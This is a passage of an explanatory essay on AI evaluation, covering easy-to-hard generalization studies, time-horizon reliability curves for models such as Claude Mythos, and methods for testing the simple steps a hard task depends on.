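If a model scores 50% on hard questions with no examples, 58% with easy ones and 60% with hard ones, the SGR is 8/10, or 80%. For Llama 2 70B it was usually between 70% and 100%, so high-school examples improved the model's scores on university questions nearly as much as university examples did. The benefit shrank as the examples got easier relative to the test questions. On university science, the SGR was 74% with questions for 13-year-olds and 57% with questions for eight-year-olds.

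These models received only about ten examples in a prompt, or 160 in training. Hase and colleagues conclude that the examples brought out knowledge the models already had. Their result is therefore little evidence of whether a model can learn a hard skill by practising easy ones.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, used more training and separated solving problems from judging solutions. They trained evaluators on level 1 to 3 competition problems, then used these evaluators to score solutions to level 4 and 5 problems. The scores helped pick out correct solutions, especially on the harder problems. Sun and colleagues conclude that judging carries over from easy to hard problems better than solving does.

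They also used an evaluator to reward a model during reinforcement learning. In one experiment, the easy supervision helped mostly on easy problems, where the model's accuracy rose from 28.2% to 45.4%. On hard problems, accuracy rose only from 12.2% to 14.9%, which is about seven more of the roughly 260 hard problems in the test.

In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) ranked the questions in six benchmarks by how difficult they were for language models, using the Rasch formula and the public results of thousands of models. They divided each benchmark into ten equal groups by difficulty and trained seven models on one group at a time. Training usually helped most on groups of similar difficulty, and it helped less as the difference in difficulty grew. Sometimes training on easy questions made a model worse at hard ones, or the reverse.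 On a set of reasoning tasks called BBH, for example, training on the hardest questions made a model worse at the easy ones.

### Why the training results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from whether researchers measured difficulty for humans or for models. Kordi and colleagues found that human measures such as school grade and question length had little consistent relation to how hard questions were for models. The number of reasoning steps correlated with model difficulty at 0.49 in one mathematics benchmark and at −0.08 in another. A set of questions that is easy by human measures can therefore include many that are hard for models. Hase and colleagues' easy examples may have covered much of the range of difficulty for models, which would make them look as useful as hard ones.

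But these human measures are only rough proxies. Kordi and colleagues didn't count how many people failed each question. Zhou and colleagues also found that expected human difficulty did predict models' errors in most of their tasks.

The studies also measured success differently. The SGR compares the gain from easy training with the gain from hard training, so it can be high even when both gains are small. If accuracy rises from 50% to 50.8% with easy examples and to 51% with hard ones, the SGR is 80%. Kordi and colleagues compared each trained model with the untrained one, so a small gain appears as a small gain. They also adjusted all of a model's weits in five passes over a single group of questions, which is more likely to damage other abilities than putting ten examples in a prompt. The hardest group may also contain more questions with wrong official answers, since almost every model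 would be marked wrong on them, and training on those questions would teach mistakes.

Kordi and colleagues conclude that success on a hard benchmark doesn't justify assuming success on an easy one. Their training experiments don't test this directly, because they measure how far an improvement spreads, not which questions a finished model can answer. When they tested Qwen3 models that hadn't been used to rank the questions by difficulty, accuracy fell steadily from the easiest group to the hardest. On average, then, a model that can answer questions that are hard for other models can also answer those that are easy for them. The inference fails when people rank difficulty by their own judgment instead.

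Reinforcement learning results from 2026 are mixed, but they give little support for training on easy problems alone. According to *POPE* (2026), adding easy problems to a set of hard ones sped up early progress, but the model eventually solved fewer hard problems than when it trained only on hard ones. In *Chart-RL* (2026), training on easy questions about charts slightly lowered scores on two benchmarks, while training on hard questions raised them by 16.8% and 11.5%. The model soon got about 90% of the easy questions right and had little left to learn from them. *Learning from Less* (2026) reports that models trained on easy counting problems failed on harder ones, whereas models trained on a mixture did well at every level.

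*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that most methods of training on small problems also helped models with larger problems in the same format. The benefit almost disappeared when the same procedure appeared in a different format. For these models, the benefit of training depended more on whether the format was familiar than on how large the problem was.

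### Reliability over long tasks

A model that is unreliable at simple steps will struggle to finish long tasks, because each step is another chance to fail. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) measures a task's length by how long it takes a person. The length at which a model succeeds half the time is its 50% time horizon, or *t*₅₀. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposed that models have a constant risk of failure for each minute of human work. The chance of finishing a task of length *t* is then

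$$S(t)=2^{-t/t_{50}}$$

and the length done 80% of the time is log₂(1/0.8) = 0.32 of the length done 50% of the time.

Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, calculated this ratio for newer models. It was about 0.2 for models from GPT-4 to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and 0.04 for people. They fitted a more flexible curve, which can be written as

$$S(t)=2^{-(t/t_{50})^k}$$

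where *k* is 1 for a constant risk, about 0.68 for these models and about 0.36 for people. A value below 1 means that the risk per minute appears to fall as the task goes on. The table shows what the three curves imply for imaginary workers who all complete half of their 16-hour tasks, which is the time horizon of Mythos.

| Task length | Constant risk (ratio 0.32) | Recent models (0.2) | Shape of the human curve (0.04) |
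|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 96% | 90% | 77% |
| 4 hours | 84% | 76% | 66% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 64 hours | 6% | 17% | 32% |

Mineault and colleagues treat a lower ratio as better. They suggest that people can monitor their own work, notice when an approach is failing and recover. In the table, the worker with the lower ratio does better on tasks longer than 16 hours but worse on shorter ones. Although both workers have the same *t*₅₀, the one with the human-shaped curve fails almost a quarter of one-hour tasks.

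The people in the data were also much less successful than Mythos at the task lengths measured. Their *t*₅₀ was about 90 minutes, and they completed about 20% of 16-hour tasks, compared with 50% for Mythos. Their 80% horizon was around four minutes (0.04 times their *t*₅₀), while that of Mythos was about three hours (0.2 times its *t*₅₀). People's success rate declines more gradually with task length, but if both curves continued unchanged, people would overtake Mythos only at about 230 hours, where both would succeed less than 2% of the time.

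The shape of a time-horizon curve may not reflect recovery from mistakes. Suppose a worker has a 50% risk of failure per hour on half of all tasks and a 10% risk on the other half, and neither risk ever changes. Overall success is 70% for one-hour tasks, 53% for two-hour tasks and 43% for three-hour tasks. The apparent risk falls from 30% in the first hour to 24% in the second and 19% in the third, because most attempts that get past the earlier hours are on the safer tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows that the curve can't distinguish such differences between tasks from a risk that declines within each task. Repeated runs of the same tasks can separate the two explanations.

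Between GPT-4 and Mythos, *t*₅₀ grew from four minutes to 16 hours, a factor of 240, while the ratio barely changed. The task lengths for other success rates therefore grew by about the same factor. If the fitted curve holds at high success rates, a model that completes half of its 16-hour tasks would still reach 99% only on tasks that take about two minutes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* warns that its data are too limited to measure even 95% reliability with confidence, so the two-minute figure is a rough extrapolation.

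### What a test result can rule out

Mineault and colleagues give an example of models failing a hard task because of a simple step. They asked three leading models of late 2025 (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro) to write a web application with three chess positions in which the player can give checkmate in one move. The models could write hundreds of lines of working code for a board with draggable pieces, but their most common failure was including invalid positions. In one, it was White's turn although Black was already in check, which the rules don't allow. When the researchers pointed out the errors to a coding agent, it kept trying the same approach instead of checking the positions with a chess library it had already imported.

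A high score on programming would not have revealed this weakness. Mineault and colleagues also examined the 37 benchmarks that developers reported when launching GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Almost none tested a basic function such as vision or language comprehension on its own, although some of GPT-4's benchmarks had. Mineault and colleagues suggest that the field now assumes models have mastered these functions. They make the same assumption about visual perception in their own classification, which is hard to reconcile with the results on tangled ropes.

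A low score on a simple task can mislead in the other direction. Someone who saw GPT-6 Astra misjudge where the letter "T" would fall might have concluded that it couldn't do research mathematics. Morris and colleagues warn that strong abilities can appear while others lag, which matters when the strong ability is dangerous. A model's failure to trace a rope in a photograph is no evidence that it can't find a security flaw in software. The failure would be relevant only if the dangerous task required tracing the rope and neither a tool nor a human accomplice could do that part.

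Safety tests also need a different standard of success from tests of everyday usefulness. A program that corrupts one file in 20 is unfit for office work. But if an attack works one time in 20, an attacker who can make 50 independent attempts has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. Tests for dangerous abilities should therefore allow many attempts and good tools and count the best result, while reliability tests should measure how often the model fails.

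### Testing the steps as well as the task

Testers can separately check the steps that a task depends on. For the chess application, they could ask a model whether a position is legal, ask it to find a checkmate, and have it program a board for positions they supply. A model that can't recognise an illegal position lacks a necessary ability. If it can recognise one but still puts illegal positions in the application, it isn't using an ability it has, and a reminder or an automatic check may be enough. Nezhurina and colleagues tested the parts of the problem about Alice's siblings in the same way.

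Testing a simple step takes more trials than testing a hard one, because people expect near-perfect success on simple steps. To show with 95% confidence that a model is at least 99% reliable, a tester needs about 300 correct answers in a row. This is practical because simple questions are usually quick to ask and check.

The trials should also vary, since repeating one question 300 times can't show whether a model would fail on a slightly different one. Zhou and colleagues describe how a model may get "Add 3913 and 92" wrong but answer correctly when the same sum is written as "3913 + 92 =". Changing the wording, numbers, format and irrelevant details would test whether a model's success depends on any of them. Kordi and colleagues also recommend including questions from the full range of difficulty. Ranking that difficulty by models' results would reveal easy questions that human judgement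 would miss.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) presents a method for predicting success on individual questions. The method rates each question's demands on several scales, estimates a model's level on each scale, and uses the demands to predict whether the model will succeed, even on new benchmarks. Unlike the Rasch model, which assigns a single ability, it allows a model to be strong on one scale and weak on another. But the predictions are limited by the choice of scales. Scales that measure only reasoning, for example, would not have predicted GPT-4's uneven results across versions of the sibling problem.
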